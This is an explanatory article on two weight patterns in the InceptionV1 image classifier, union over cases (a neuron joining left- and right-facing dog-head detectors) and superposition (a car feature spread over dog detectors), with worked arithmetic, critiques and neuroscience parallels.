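# Union over cases and superposition in the weights of InceptionV1

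## InceptionV1, its neurons and the weights that connect them

Union over cases and superposition are two patterns in the weights of InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported both in *Zoom In* after tracing, neuron by neuron, how the network builds its detectors. In a union over cases, separate detectors for variants of one thing feed a single neuron that responds to any of them. For example, one neuron combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. In superposition, the network spreads one feature over many neurons that mostly respond to other things. For example, it spreads a car detector over dog detectors. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out from a network's weights what the network computes.

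### The network

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, won the 2014 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, which it learned from about 1.2 million training images. An ensemble of seven copies left the right label out of its top five guesses on 6.67% of the test images, compared with 10.07% for a single copy given one crop of each image. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, some as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, so dog detectors come up often in this report.

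The network is 22 layers deep, counting only layers with weights. Researchers call the three plain layers nearest the image conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, and the nine larger blocks after them mixed3a to mixed5b. Each layer's output is a grid of positions laid over the image, with a list of numbers at every position. In mixed4c, for example, the grid is 14 by 14 and each position holds 512 numbers. Each slot in that list is a channel. In the literature on this network, a neuron, or unit, is a channel, a single detector that the network applies with the same weights at every position in the image.

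To compute a neuron's value at one position, the network takes a small window of the previous layer around that position, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers call the last step a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. In symbols, neuron *j* at position *p* has the value

$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

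where *i* runs over the neurons of the previous layer, *d* runs over the offsets within the window, and *b* is the constant.

Between one earlier neuron *i* and one later neuron *j*, there is one weight per offset, so a 5 by 5 window gives a 5×5 grid of weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) treat such grids as small pictures, and most of the evidence for both patterns consists of them. A positive entry means that activity of the earlier neuron at that spot excites the later neuron, and a negative entry means that it inhibits the later neuron. If the entry at the left end of the middle row is 0.4 and the earlier neuron has the value 5 there, that weight adds 2 to the later neuron's sum.

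Each curve detector in mixed3b responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid connecting them lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. When their orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. The later neuron therefore adds up short pieces of curve that lie end to end along a longer one, and subtracts pieces that bend the opposite way.

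Each of the nine blocks, or Inception modules, runs four branches side by side and concatenates their outputs. The branches are a 1×1 convolution (a window of a single position), a 3×3 convolution, a 5×5 convolution, and a pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. Large windows over many channels need many weights, so a 1×1 convolution first reduces the channels to a narrow bottleneck. The 5×5 branch of mixed4c reduces 512 incoming channels to 24 and then computes 64 new ones from them, which takes about 51,000 weights instead of the roughly 819,000 that a direct 5×5 convolution would need. Many published grids, including those by Olah and colleagues, multiply the 1×1 and the larger convolution together and ignore the ReLU between them.

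### How a neuron gets its label

A grid of weights means little until one knows what the neurons at its two ends respond to. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about the project (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), compares the position to reading a program whose variables have lost their meanings, and proposes to understand the neurons first and the weights second. He put the team's progress at about 3,000 neurons understood "quite well" out of some 10,000, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. (The 10,000 must count more than the twelve named layers, whose outputs add up to 5,808 channels in the 2014 design.)

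Researchers label neurons mainly with two methods. The first is feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and change the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Without further constraints, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that activates the neuron. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps, so that only more robust patterns remain. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate. The second method is to collect dataset examples, which are photographs from ImageNet that activate the neuron, ideally at weak and middling strengths as well as at the maximum.

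Photographs and feature visualizations make up for each other's weaknesses. Photographs alone don't show whether a neuron responds to a feature or to something that tends to appear with it. Neuron 409 of mixed4b fires for photographs of dogs' heads, but so would a detector for snouts or for the kind of fur that grows only on heads. Olah therefore turns to the feature visualization, which contains a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head. A feature visualization, however, usually shows one extreme case. The one for unit 143 of mixed4a suggests the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and they concluded that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

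A label such as "dog head detector" is a researcher's conclusion from a handful of tests, and some neurons have been tested much more than others. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and its neighbour started, and rebuilt the detectors with weights they set by hand. They still acknowledged that a curve detector might fire for some rare second kind of stimulus.

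### Features, directions and mixed neurons

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a number that depends on the image, such as how strongly a floppy ear is present. The network may represent a feature as one neuron or as a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If *x* is the list of activations at a position and *v* is the list of combining weights, the feature's value is the dot product *v · x*. A single neuron is the special case in which one entry of *v* is 1 and the rest are 0. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The weight between a direction *v* in one layer and a direction *u* in the next is *vWuᵀ*, where *W* holds the weights between the neurons of the two layers.

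Single neurons are a reasonable place to start. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seem interpretable too, but less often than neurons do.

A pure neuron, which later papers call monosemantic, responds to a single feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is 4e:55, unit 55 of mixed4e. The 2017 article showed it responding to cats, foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues describe it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing subtler that the three share, which is evidence against a hidden common factor such as a rounded shape.

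Neurons with several meanings make weights hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single grid of weights stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately. In 2020, "Zoom In" only suggested that it might be possible to solve this by "unfolding" a network into pure features or by training networks that never form such neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

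The tool that researchers have since used most for this purpose is the sparse autoencoder, a second, small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It takes the activation vector *x* and approximates it as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each *d* is a learned direction and each *f* says how active that direction is, with zero for most of them. Training rewards an accurate copy of *x* and penalises the total activity, which keeps the sum short. The set holds more directions than the layer has neurons, on the theory that the layer stores more features than it has neurons to give them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, for instance, split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into 4,096 features.

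Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. A mixed3b neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations decomposed mainly into one feature for each orientation and a leftover feature for both. The leftover feature weakened as the sparsity penalty rose. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied mixed4a through mixed4e with a variant that keeps only the 32 most active directions.

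In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and measured how many of these features trained autoencoders recovered. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered 7 to 9%, and the top-k type, which Bozoukov uses, recovered 43%. On real language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on a standard interpretability measure, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The study did not test InceptionV1, but a learned feature that looks clean to a human reader is weak evidence, taken alone, that the network uses that feature.

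### The Circuits thread

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that the online machine-learning journal Distill published from March 2020. The plan was to study one well-known model neuron by neuron, and its roughly 10,000 neurons were few enough for a group effort. Distill invited critical commentary alongside the articles and asked readers to treat the contents as "early stage exploratory research".

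Olah and colleagues rested the project on three claims, which they labelled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks; they correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, a claim they call universality.

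"Zoom In" models its three claims, about features, circuits and universality, on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology and the third was badly wrong, but "Zoom In" sees value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it may prove wrong. It supports the claims about features and circuits with worked examples from InceptionV1. For universality it has only what it calls anecdotal evidence that a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, also appear in other image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG19.

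While collecting circuits, they kept noticing the same abstract arrangements, which they called motifs. Nick Cammarata, the second author, took the term from systems biology, where it means a pattern that recurs in complex graphs such as gene regulation networks. Biologists can search for motifs systematically because their graphs have few connections. In InceptionV1, almost every neuron has some weight to almost every neuron in its input, and Olah listed as an open question whether a similar method would work there. In 2020, "motif" meant a pattern that experienced readers of weights kept seeing, and no one had counted how often such patterns occurred.

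The article names three recurring patterns in the weights: equivariance, union over cases and superposition. The curve detectors show equivariance. They are a family of neurons that detect the same thing in different orientations, and their weights rotate with the orientation. The dog-head circuit shows union over cases, and the car circuit shows superposition. Equivariance concerns how the members of a family resemble one another, while the other two patterns concern what ends up together in one neuron. Researchers have since argued over what union over cases and superposition show about how a network stores its features.

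## Joining left- and right-facing dog heads into one detector

ImageNet labels a dog by its breed, whichever way the dog faces. A network that predicts those labels has to treat a photograph and its mirror image alike, although the snout, eyes and neck are in different places in the two. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 builds separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads over several layers and only then joins them. A simpler solution would be a neuron that responds to snout, eyes and fur anywhere in its window, in any arrangement.

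### Two mirrored pathways

The circuit runs across four layers. In the first three, one set of neurons responds to left-facing dog heads and another to right-facing ones. Between these layers, each set excites the next layer's neurons for the same direction and has negative weights to those for the opposite direction, so evidence for a left-facing head reduces the response to a right-facing one, and vice versa. Both sets in the third layer excite the same neurons in the fourth, which respond to dog heads facing in either direction.

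Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that in the middle layers, rotated copies of a feature, such as the curve detectors, become less prominent, while pairs that differ by a left-right flip become common. These mirrored pairs include detectors for dog snouts, S-shaped curves, and humans standing beside animals. Some detectors for animal parts are directional even earlier. For example, unit 372 of mixed3b appears to respond to left-oriented whiskers.

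The weights also depend on position. When a dog faces left, its head lies to the left of its neck. In the dog-head circuit, the head detector excites the neuron for left-facing heads with necks only on the left, and the neuron for right-facing ones only on the right. The neurons for a human beside an animal have similar weights. Human detectors excite them on the side where the human belongs and inhibit them on the other, and dog detectors inhibit them on the human's side. These one-sided weights are the best evidence for the authors' reading, because a neuron that detected a jumble of parts would have positive weights from the head detector all over its window.

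The circuit surprised Olah and colleagues because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors, could have produced a jumble detector, which is simpler. They add in a note that eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways, which bypass the left and right ones. They don't say how much of the response comes through each route. The larger the direct share, the more the final neuron resembles the jumble detector. The left and right pathways must matter to some extent if, as Olah says in one line of his talk, removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector makes the network misclassify animals that face right.

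### Where the snouts meet

The left- and right-facing head detectors each connect to the invariant neuron through a grid of weights. Both grids are positive at the centre, but the positive region extends from there in a different direction in each. According to Olah and colleagues, this lets the snouts converge on a single point.

Suppose a head detector is most active at the middle of a head, and the snout lies one grid cell from there in the direction the dog faces. When the snout is at the invariant neuron's position, the left-facing detector is active one cell to the right for a left-facing dog, and the right-facing detector is active one cell to the left for a right-facing dog. The invariant neuron therefore needs positive weights to the right of centre for left-facing heads and to the left of centre for right-facing ones. With these weights, the neuron activates at the snout's position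 whichever way the dog faces.

The equivariance article includes this step among its examples and points out that the weights flip between the two inputs. It follows from the flip that the neuron gives the same response to a picture and to its mirror image. Let *L(d)* and *R(d)* be the activities of the two head detectors at horizontal offset *d* from the neuron, and let *W* be the weights. The neuron's input is

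$$S = \sum_d W_L(d)\,L(d) + \sum_d W_R(d)\,R(d)$$

and the flip means that *W_R(d) = W_L(−d)*. Now mirror the picture about the neuron's position. Every left-facing head becomes a right-facing head on the other side, so the new *L(d)* is the old *R(−d)*, and the new *R(d)* is the old *L(−d)*. Substituting these and then replacing *d* with *−d* throughout gives

$$S' = \sum_d W_L(-d)\,R(d) + \sum_d W_R(-d)\,L(d) = \sum_d W_R(d)\,R(d) + \sum_d W_L(d)\,L(d) = S$$

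The equality is exact only if the two detectors are exact mirror images. Olah and colleagues warn that members of such a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception. The derivation also covers only the flip, so it doesn't show how the neuron responds to a dog that faces the camera or tilts its head.

"Zoom In" supports the broader claim that the final neuron is pose-invariant with dataset examples and a feature visualization whose geometry no real head could have. It adds that one could render a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles and measure the neuron's response to each. The authors interpret the neuron as having one meaning with several facets, but that interpretation needs a separate defence.

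### How inhibition changes the union

Olah and colleagues remark that the mutual inhibition gives the circuit "some XOR like properties". In logic, an OR is true when at least one of its inputs is true, while an XOR is true when exactly one is. A small model shows how the strength of the inhibition moves the circuit from one to the other. Let *L* and *R* be the activities of the two head detectors, each between 0 and 1, and let *k* be the strength with which each inhibits the other. Each detector loses *k* times the other's activity, a ReLU removes anything below zero, and the invariant neuron adds up what is left:

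$$U = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - kR) + \mathrm{ReLU}(R - kL)$$

| Input (*L*, *R*) | *k* = 0 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

When one detector is fully active and the other is inactive, *U* = 1 for any inhibition strength *k*. When both are fully active, *U* = 2(1 − *k*) for any *k* up to 1. The neuron therefore computes a sum at *k* = 0, an OR at *k* = 0.5, and an XOR at *k* = 1. At *k* = 1, at most one of the two terms can be above zero, so *U* equals the absolute value of *L* − *R*, a function that superposition researchers trained small networks to compute in 2022.

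With *k* = 0.5, *U* behaves like an OR only when each detector is fully on or fully off. If *L* stays at 1 while *R* rises from 0 to 1, *U* falls from 1 to 0.75 and then rises back to 1. Because of the inhibition, a head with clear left-facing features and a few right-facing ones scores lower than one with only the left-facing features.

The ReLU between the inhibition and the sum is essential. Without it, the two terms would add up to (1 − *k*)(*L* + *R*), so inhibition would only scale down the plain sum, and at *k* = 1 the neuron would never respond. The invariant neuron also couldn't compute an XOR directly from *L* and *R*. With weights *w_L* and *w_R* and a constant *b*, it responds to each detector alone only if *w_L* + *b* > 0 and *w_R* + *b* > 0. Adding these gives *w_L* + *w_R* + *b* > −*b*. The neuron must be inactive when neither detector is active, so −*b* ≥ 0, which means the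 neuron also responds when both are active. An XOR therefore needs inhibition in an earlier layer than the union, which is the order Olah and colleagues describe.

Repeating the inhibition over several layers strengthens its effect. As long as both detectors stay active, each round multiplies the difference between them by 1 + *k* and their sum by 1 − *k*. If *k* = 0.5 and the detectors start at *L* = 1 and *R* = 0.6, their values are 0.7 and 0.1 after one round, and 0.65 and 0 after two. A detector that is active alone keeps its value of 1, while two equally active detectors each lose half their value per round. After three rounds, two detectors that both started at 1 send a total of 0.25 to the invariant neuron, a quarter of what a single active detector sends. Moderate inhibition at every layer can therefore add up to something close to an XOR. The actual circuit also receives new evidence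 at each layer, and Olah and colleagues give no figure for *k*, so these numbers illustrate what such wiring can do and are not measurements of InceptionV1.

An XOR may not fit the label "pose-invariant". A dog that faces the camera is nearly symmetrical and may activate both detectors about equally. In that case, strong inhibition would cancel the response to one of the most common poses in dog photographs. Perhaps the inhibition is weak enough to leave some response when both detectors are equally active, or perhaps the more direct pathways supply the response to frontal views. It is unclear from the published description which explanation is right. Two dogs that face opposite ways in distant parts of a photograph would not cancel each other's responses, because the network computes the sums separately at every position.

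The weights of a union also resemble those of a circuit that detects several parts together. The equivariance article classes the dog-head step as "equivariant→invariant", meaning that a family of transformed detectors feeds a neuron that ignores the transformation. The same class includes circle detectors, which take input from curve detectors in every orientation through weights that rotate with the orientation. However, a circle contains all of its curves at once, while a dog's head faces one way at a time. In the model above, with *k* = 0, adding a constant of −1.5 before a final ReLU would make the neuron compute an AND, responding only when *L* and *R* were both strong, without changing the weights. In the dog-head circuit, the mutual inhibition is what shows that left and right are alternatives rather than parts of one whole.

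### Edges, hues and boundaries

The network joins cases in this way well before the layers that detect dogs. Most units in conv2d0 are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of light and dark stripes at one orientation. The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other, so one responds where the other's weighted sum would be negative. In conv2d1 the network combines them into complex Gabor units, which respond to an edge at one orientation largely regardless of which side is dark or exactly where the edge falls. The circuits researchers regard these units as an early case of union over cases.

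The arithmetic is the simplest instance of the absolute-value form. If *g* is the raw response of one filter, its partner's raw response is −*g*, and a unit that both excite equally computes roughly

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-g) = |g|$$

Here the two cases exclude each other without inhibition, since *g* and −*g* can't both be positive. Left-facing and right-facing head detectors, however, can both be active, so the network has to learn weights that make them compete. conv2d1 is also a 1×1 convolution, with just one weight between each pair of neurons, so the union needs no spatial arrangement of weights.

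Combining opposite polarities doesn't by itself remove the dependence on position. As a striped pattern slides across the filter, *g* rises and falls like a cosine, so |*g*| still drops to zero twice in each cycle. A standard remedy in vision science is a quadrature pair, two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* (1985) models human motion perception by squaring the outputs of such pairs and adding them. Because cos² + sin² = 1, the sum stays constant as the stripes move. Adding absolute values instead gives |cos| + |sin|, which varies only between 1 and about 1.41. Complex Gabor units take input from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, which could keep their response from dropping to zero in the same way.

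Two layers of the network join other kinds of cases. Line detectors are excited by colour-contrast detectors of every hue when the colours change across the line, and inhibited by those where the colours change along it. This shows that a union can discard one property of its inputs, here hue, and preserve another, here orientation. In mixed3a, the large weights into the black-and-white detectors are almost all negative and come from detectors for many different colours. Any one colour is enough to silence a black-and-white detector, so it roughly computes the negation of an OR.

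The boundary detectors of mixed3b are closer to the dog-head circuit, because the cases they join are mirror images. They respond to the edges of objects using several cues, the most important of which may come from the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its window and smooth or blurred texture on the other, as when a sharp object is in front of an out-of-focus background. A boundary detector takes input from neurons for both directions of change, fine to smooth and smooth to fine, and does the same for colour. It therefore responds to a change largely regardless of which side the object is on.

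### Precedents in the visual cortex

Hubel and Wiesel (1962) proposed this kind of wiring after recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells responded to an edge or bar only when both its orientation and its position were right, while complex cells responded to the orientation over a wider area. They suggested that a complex cell takes input from many simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least some of them. They noted that complex cells would then be "less selective" than the cells that feed them, whereas specificity had increased at earlier stages. They called the scheme tentative and had no direct evidence of the connections, whereas researchers can read the connections into InceptionV1's complex Gabor units in conv2d1 from the network's weights.

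Cells in the macaque brain are a closer parallel to the dog heads. *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System* (Freiwald and Tsao, 2010) reports recordings from connected patches that respond to faces. In the middle patches, ML and MF, cells that preferred profiles responded to only the left or only the right one. In the next patch, AL, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to a full profile as to a frontal face. On average, these cells responded 92% as strongly to their less preferred profile as to their preferred one. Of 57 AL cells tested with heads in many orientations, 43 had two separate response peaks at mirror-symmetric orientations. In the furthest patch, AM, cells responded almost the same way regardless of viewpoint. Average response times rose from 88 milliseconds in ML and MF to 104 in AL and 124 in AM,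 which fits a sequence of stages.

To explain these results, Freiwald and Tsao sketched a model in which each AL neuron pools the two mirror-symmetric views of a face. The model includes inhibition between neurons for profiles and neurons for frontal views, and between neurons for different individuals. InceptionV1 also pools mirrored views, but its inhibition is between neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads.

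In *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016) derived the AL stage from a learning rule. In their model, a neuron receives views of a face turning from left profile to right profile. Because faces are roughly symmetrical, the set of views contains the mirror image of each view. Oja's rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together and limits their total strength, so that a neuron's weights converge on a principal component of its inputs. Leibo and colleagues prove that for such a set of views, each component is either symmetric or antisymmetric. Antisymmetric weights compute a left-facing total minus a right-facing one. The sign of this difference changes when the face turns around, so the model needs a further step to remove the sign, such as squaring. Taking the absolute value of *L* −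 *R* also removes it, and the dog-head model at *k* = 1 does this with two ReLUs. In the learning model, as in the XOR, a perfectly symmetrical view gives a response of zero.

*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) complicates the contrast between two organized pathways and a jumble. The researchers rendered 3D models of faces, animals, chairs and other objects from nine angles and measured how far a layer distinguished between views while treating mirrored views alike. On their index, which has a maximum of 1, AlexNet stayed below 0.1 for faces and animals in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each neuron takes input from the whole image. Replacing that layer with an average of each channel over all positions gave very similar levels, so the jump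 did not require weights learned specifically to join the views.

Farzmahdi and colleagues traced this tuning to the training labels. They trained a network on photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored, and gave a mirrored 7 the same label as an ordinary 7. The network developed mirror-symmetric tuning even for faces, which were not in its training data. When they used the same pictures but gave the mirrored digits ten separate labels, most of the tuning disappeared. ImageNet's breed labels are also the same whichever way the dog faces. That helps to explain why InceptionV1 has neurons that treat both directions alike, but a jumble detector would fit the labels too.

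In AlexNet, mirror-symmetric tuning seems to depend little on how the parts of an image are arranged. Farzmahdi and colleagues kept only the quarter of each image that contributed most to the responses of mirror-symmetric units, cut it into patches and shuffled them. The units largely kept their mirror-symmetric tuning. The study tested eight architectures, but not InceptionV1, and it measured the late layers, which pool over the whole image, while the dog-head circuit joins left- and right-facing heads in a convolutional layer with a small window. Even so, a neuron's similar response to left- and right-facing heads is weak evidence for two pathways, because a neuron that ignores the arrangement of parts can respond the same way.

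## Spreading a car detector over dog detectors

In the dog-head circuit, several detectors feed one neuron that responds to any of them. In the car circuit, the next example in "Zoom In", one clean car neuron instead feeds several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

### The car neuron in mixed4c

The car neuron is unit 447 of mixed4c. From its weights, Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to windows at the top of its convolutional window and wheels at the bottom. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah describes a third input, a car-body detector, whose excitatory weights cover most of the window but are strongest in the lower part. He calls this a "very simple, crude recipe" for a car. Unlike the left- and right-facing heads in the dog circuit, windows, wheels and bodywork normally appear together, so each supplies only part of the total excitation.

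The published evidence for this step is three grids of weights, from units 237, 373 and 491 of mixed4b to the car neuron, unit 447. If the channels are numbered from zero in the order of the branches, unit 447 is the last neuron of the 5×5 branch, so each grid has 25 entries. mixed4b has 512 channels, so about 12,800 multiplied-out weights lead into the car neuron. The three grids contain 75 of them, or 0.6%.

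Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, object that the three-input diagram of this circuit leaves out every other connection into the car neuron. They ask what justifies choosing those three inputs, and how closely the neuron's responses would match the original ones if only those inputs remained. They also ask how the network builds the window, wheel and car-body detectors.

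To answer such questions in general, they removed connections from a network and correlated a neuron's remaining responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs with its original ones. They tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several networks, including Inception. Choosing which connections to keep by their estimated effect on the neuron preserved its responses better than choosing them by the size of their weights. Neurons also differed widely in how many connections they could lose. A large, tidy grid is therefore a reason to suspect that an input matters, but its size alone doesn't establish how much.

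Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives a partial reply. He treats the feature visualizations of windows and wheels as variable names, and the weights as the code that defines a car in terms of those variables. Anyone who doubts the name "wheel detector" can examine the weights into that neuron, and so on back to the image. This addresses how the parts are computed, though it takes a great deal of work. It leaves open what the other 509 inputs contribute.

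### Into the dog detectors of mixed4d

Olah and colleagues report that in the next layer, mixed4d, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem primarily to do something else, in particular to detect dogs, rather than forming another, perhaps more refined, car neuron. Their figure connects unit 447 to three mixed4d units, 241, 277 and 417. They don't say how many such neurons there are. They also don't compare the weights from the car neuron with the weights that the same three units receive from dog detectors in mixed4c, so it is hard to tell how large a part cars play in their responses. Olah later said that many neurons "all a little bit contribute" to representing a car.

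If the contribution is that small, photographs of cars should mostly activate these dog detectors weakly, so someone who looks only at the strongest examples would miss them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah says that even InceptionV1's cleanest neurons become harder to interpret at around 5% of their maximum activation. A curve detector that is 5% active is often not responding to a curve. He says this may be noise, or the neuron may be doing something else at that level.

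It is harder to show that mixed4d has no pure car neuron than to show that mixed4c has one, because showing absence requires inspecting all 528 neurons in the layer rather than finding a single good example. By Olah's own count, the team did not yet understand most of the network's neurons well, and the article doesn't describe how the team searched mixed4d.

The article also doesn't show any weights that read the car back out of the dog detectors. The layers of InceptionV1 form a single chain, so any information about cars that reaches the end of the network has to pass through mixed4d's 528 channels. Some of it could pass as wheels and windows, which a later layer could combine into a car again. To show that the network uses the spread-out version, one would need a neuron in mixed4e that combines the dog detectors in the right proportions and responds to cars. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55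 is in that layer and responds to both cars and cats, but Olah and colleagues don't connect it to the car circuit.

A sparse autoencoder trained on mixed4d could look for the car feature directly. If the 2020 reading is right, one of its learned directions should respond to cars and have many of its largest entries on dog neurons. Gorton found features spread over several neurons, but only in the layers up to mixed3b. The neurons most involved in these features were, to varying degrees, polysemantic or only vaguely related to the feature. One feature, a general boundary detector, had its largest weight on unit 376 of mixed3b, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side. This mixture is much milder than one of cars and dogs, because both the feature and the neuron concern boundaries.

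### The argument that the mixing is deliberate

Olah and colleagues conclude from this one circuit that polysemantic neurons in general are "in some sense, deliberate". The network has a neuron for cars alone in mixed4c, and the weights into mixed4d add this neuron's output to neurons for dogs. The network has therefore separated cars from dogs before it mixes them, so the mixture can't be an unavoidable by-product of earlier processing that entangled the two.

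The architecture supports the middle step of the argument more strongly than the article does. mixed4d has a 1×1 branch with 112 neurons, any of which could copy the car neuron exactly, with a weight of 1 from unit 447 and every other weight and the constant set to zero. (The ReLU changes nothing, since activations are never negative.) The network could therefore have kept a clean car signal in mixed4d using only one of the layer's 528 neurons.

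"Deliberate" is harder to defend. Gradient descent has no intentions, which Olah and colleagues acknowledge by writing "in some sense". The word most naturally means that training favoured the mixture because it reduced the network's error compared with the alternatives. The circuit doesn't establish this. It rules out one way in which the mixture could have been forced, but training might also have left the mixture in place because it did little harm, and later critics argue that mixed neurons can form in networks with neurons to spare. To show that the mixture is useful as well as unforced, Olah and colleagues need to identify a benefit, and they propose one.

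### Saving neurons

"Zoom In" says the network presumably spreads the car feature over dog detectors to conserve neurons for more important tasks. The dog detectors already exist and are not needed for the many photographs without a dog. If a car activates a particular combination of them, a later layer can recognise the combination, so the network doesn't have to reserve a neuron for cars. The article also explains polysemantic neurons this way. A neuron that carries part of another feature responds to that feature as well as to its own, so the same weights that spread a feature over many neurons also give those neurons several meanings.

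Olah's slides on the Circuits thread are more cautious, listing as open questions why polysemanticity forms and whether there are "hidden features" that researchers never see because each is always a small part of many neurons. The car feature was easy to notice because it had a pure neuron one layer earlier, whose outgoing weights researchers could follow. The same method would miss a feature that never had its own neuron, so we can't tell from circuits like this one how many such features there are.

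In his 2023 talk, Olah suggested that especially important and common features get pure neurons, while rarer or less important features share neurons. The frequency of cars can't explain the change between mixed4c and mixed4d, because both layers process the same photographs. A shortage of neurons can't explain it alone either, as mixed4d has 16 more channels than mixed4c. The change would have to come from more features competing for neurons in mixed4d, or from the layers after it gaining less from an exact car value. On the podcast, Olah leans towards the second explanation, suggesting that the network perhaps has little more to compute about cars at that point and only stores the feature for later. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which developed the idea into a general theory, reports that the proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, which would fit growing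 competition.

The article gives the geometric reason why sharing is possible in a footnote. Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product is zero, in which case a readout along one is unaffected by activity along the other. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with *n*. A standard probability argument gives a sense of the numbers. Take *M* vectors of length 1 whose entries are all +1/√*n* or −1/√*n*, with signs chosen by coin flips. The chance that a given pair has a dot product of more than ε in size is at most 2*e*^(−*n*ε²/2). There are fewer than *M*²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs keeps every pair within ε as long as

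$$M \le e^{\,n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For the 528 dimensions of mixed4d and a tolerance of ε = 0.3, this simple bound guarantees over 140,000 directions. For ε = 0.2 it guarantees only 196, fewer than the 528 directions that can be exactly orthogonal. The true maximum may be far higher, but the exponential growth in the number of directions is useful only if later layers can tolerate some overlap between them.

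The footnote also doesn't mention that activations can't be negative after a ReLU, so two patterns of activation can be orthogonal only if they have no active neuron in common. Half the entries in the coin-flip vectors are negative. The weights that read a feature out can have negative entries, but a feature can't produce such a pattern of activation on its own. A car that activates neurons belonging to dog features therefore always overlaps with those features. The network can reduce the overlap by spreading the car thinly over many neurons, and can subtract some of what remains when it reads a feature out.

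### Four dog neurons and one car

Suppose a layer has four neurons, each of which holds one dog feature, *A* to *D*. Feature *A* alone gives the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), *B* gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The network stores the car as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a vector of length 1 that has a dot product of 0.5 with each dog feature. When several features are active, their patterns add up. A neuron in the next layer reads out the car as

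$$\text{car}(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5\,(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4) - 0.5\big)$$

and another reads out dog feature *A* with the weights (1, −1/3, −1/3, −1/3):

$$\text{dog}_A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(x_2+x_3+x_4)\big)$$

| Active features | Activations | Car readout | Dog *A* readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| *A* | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
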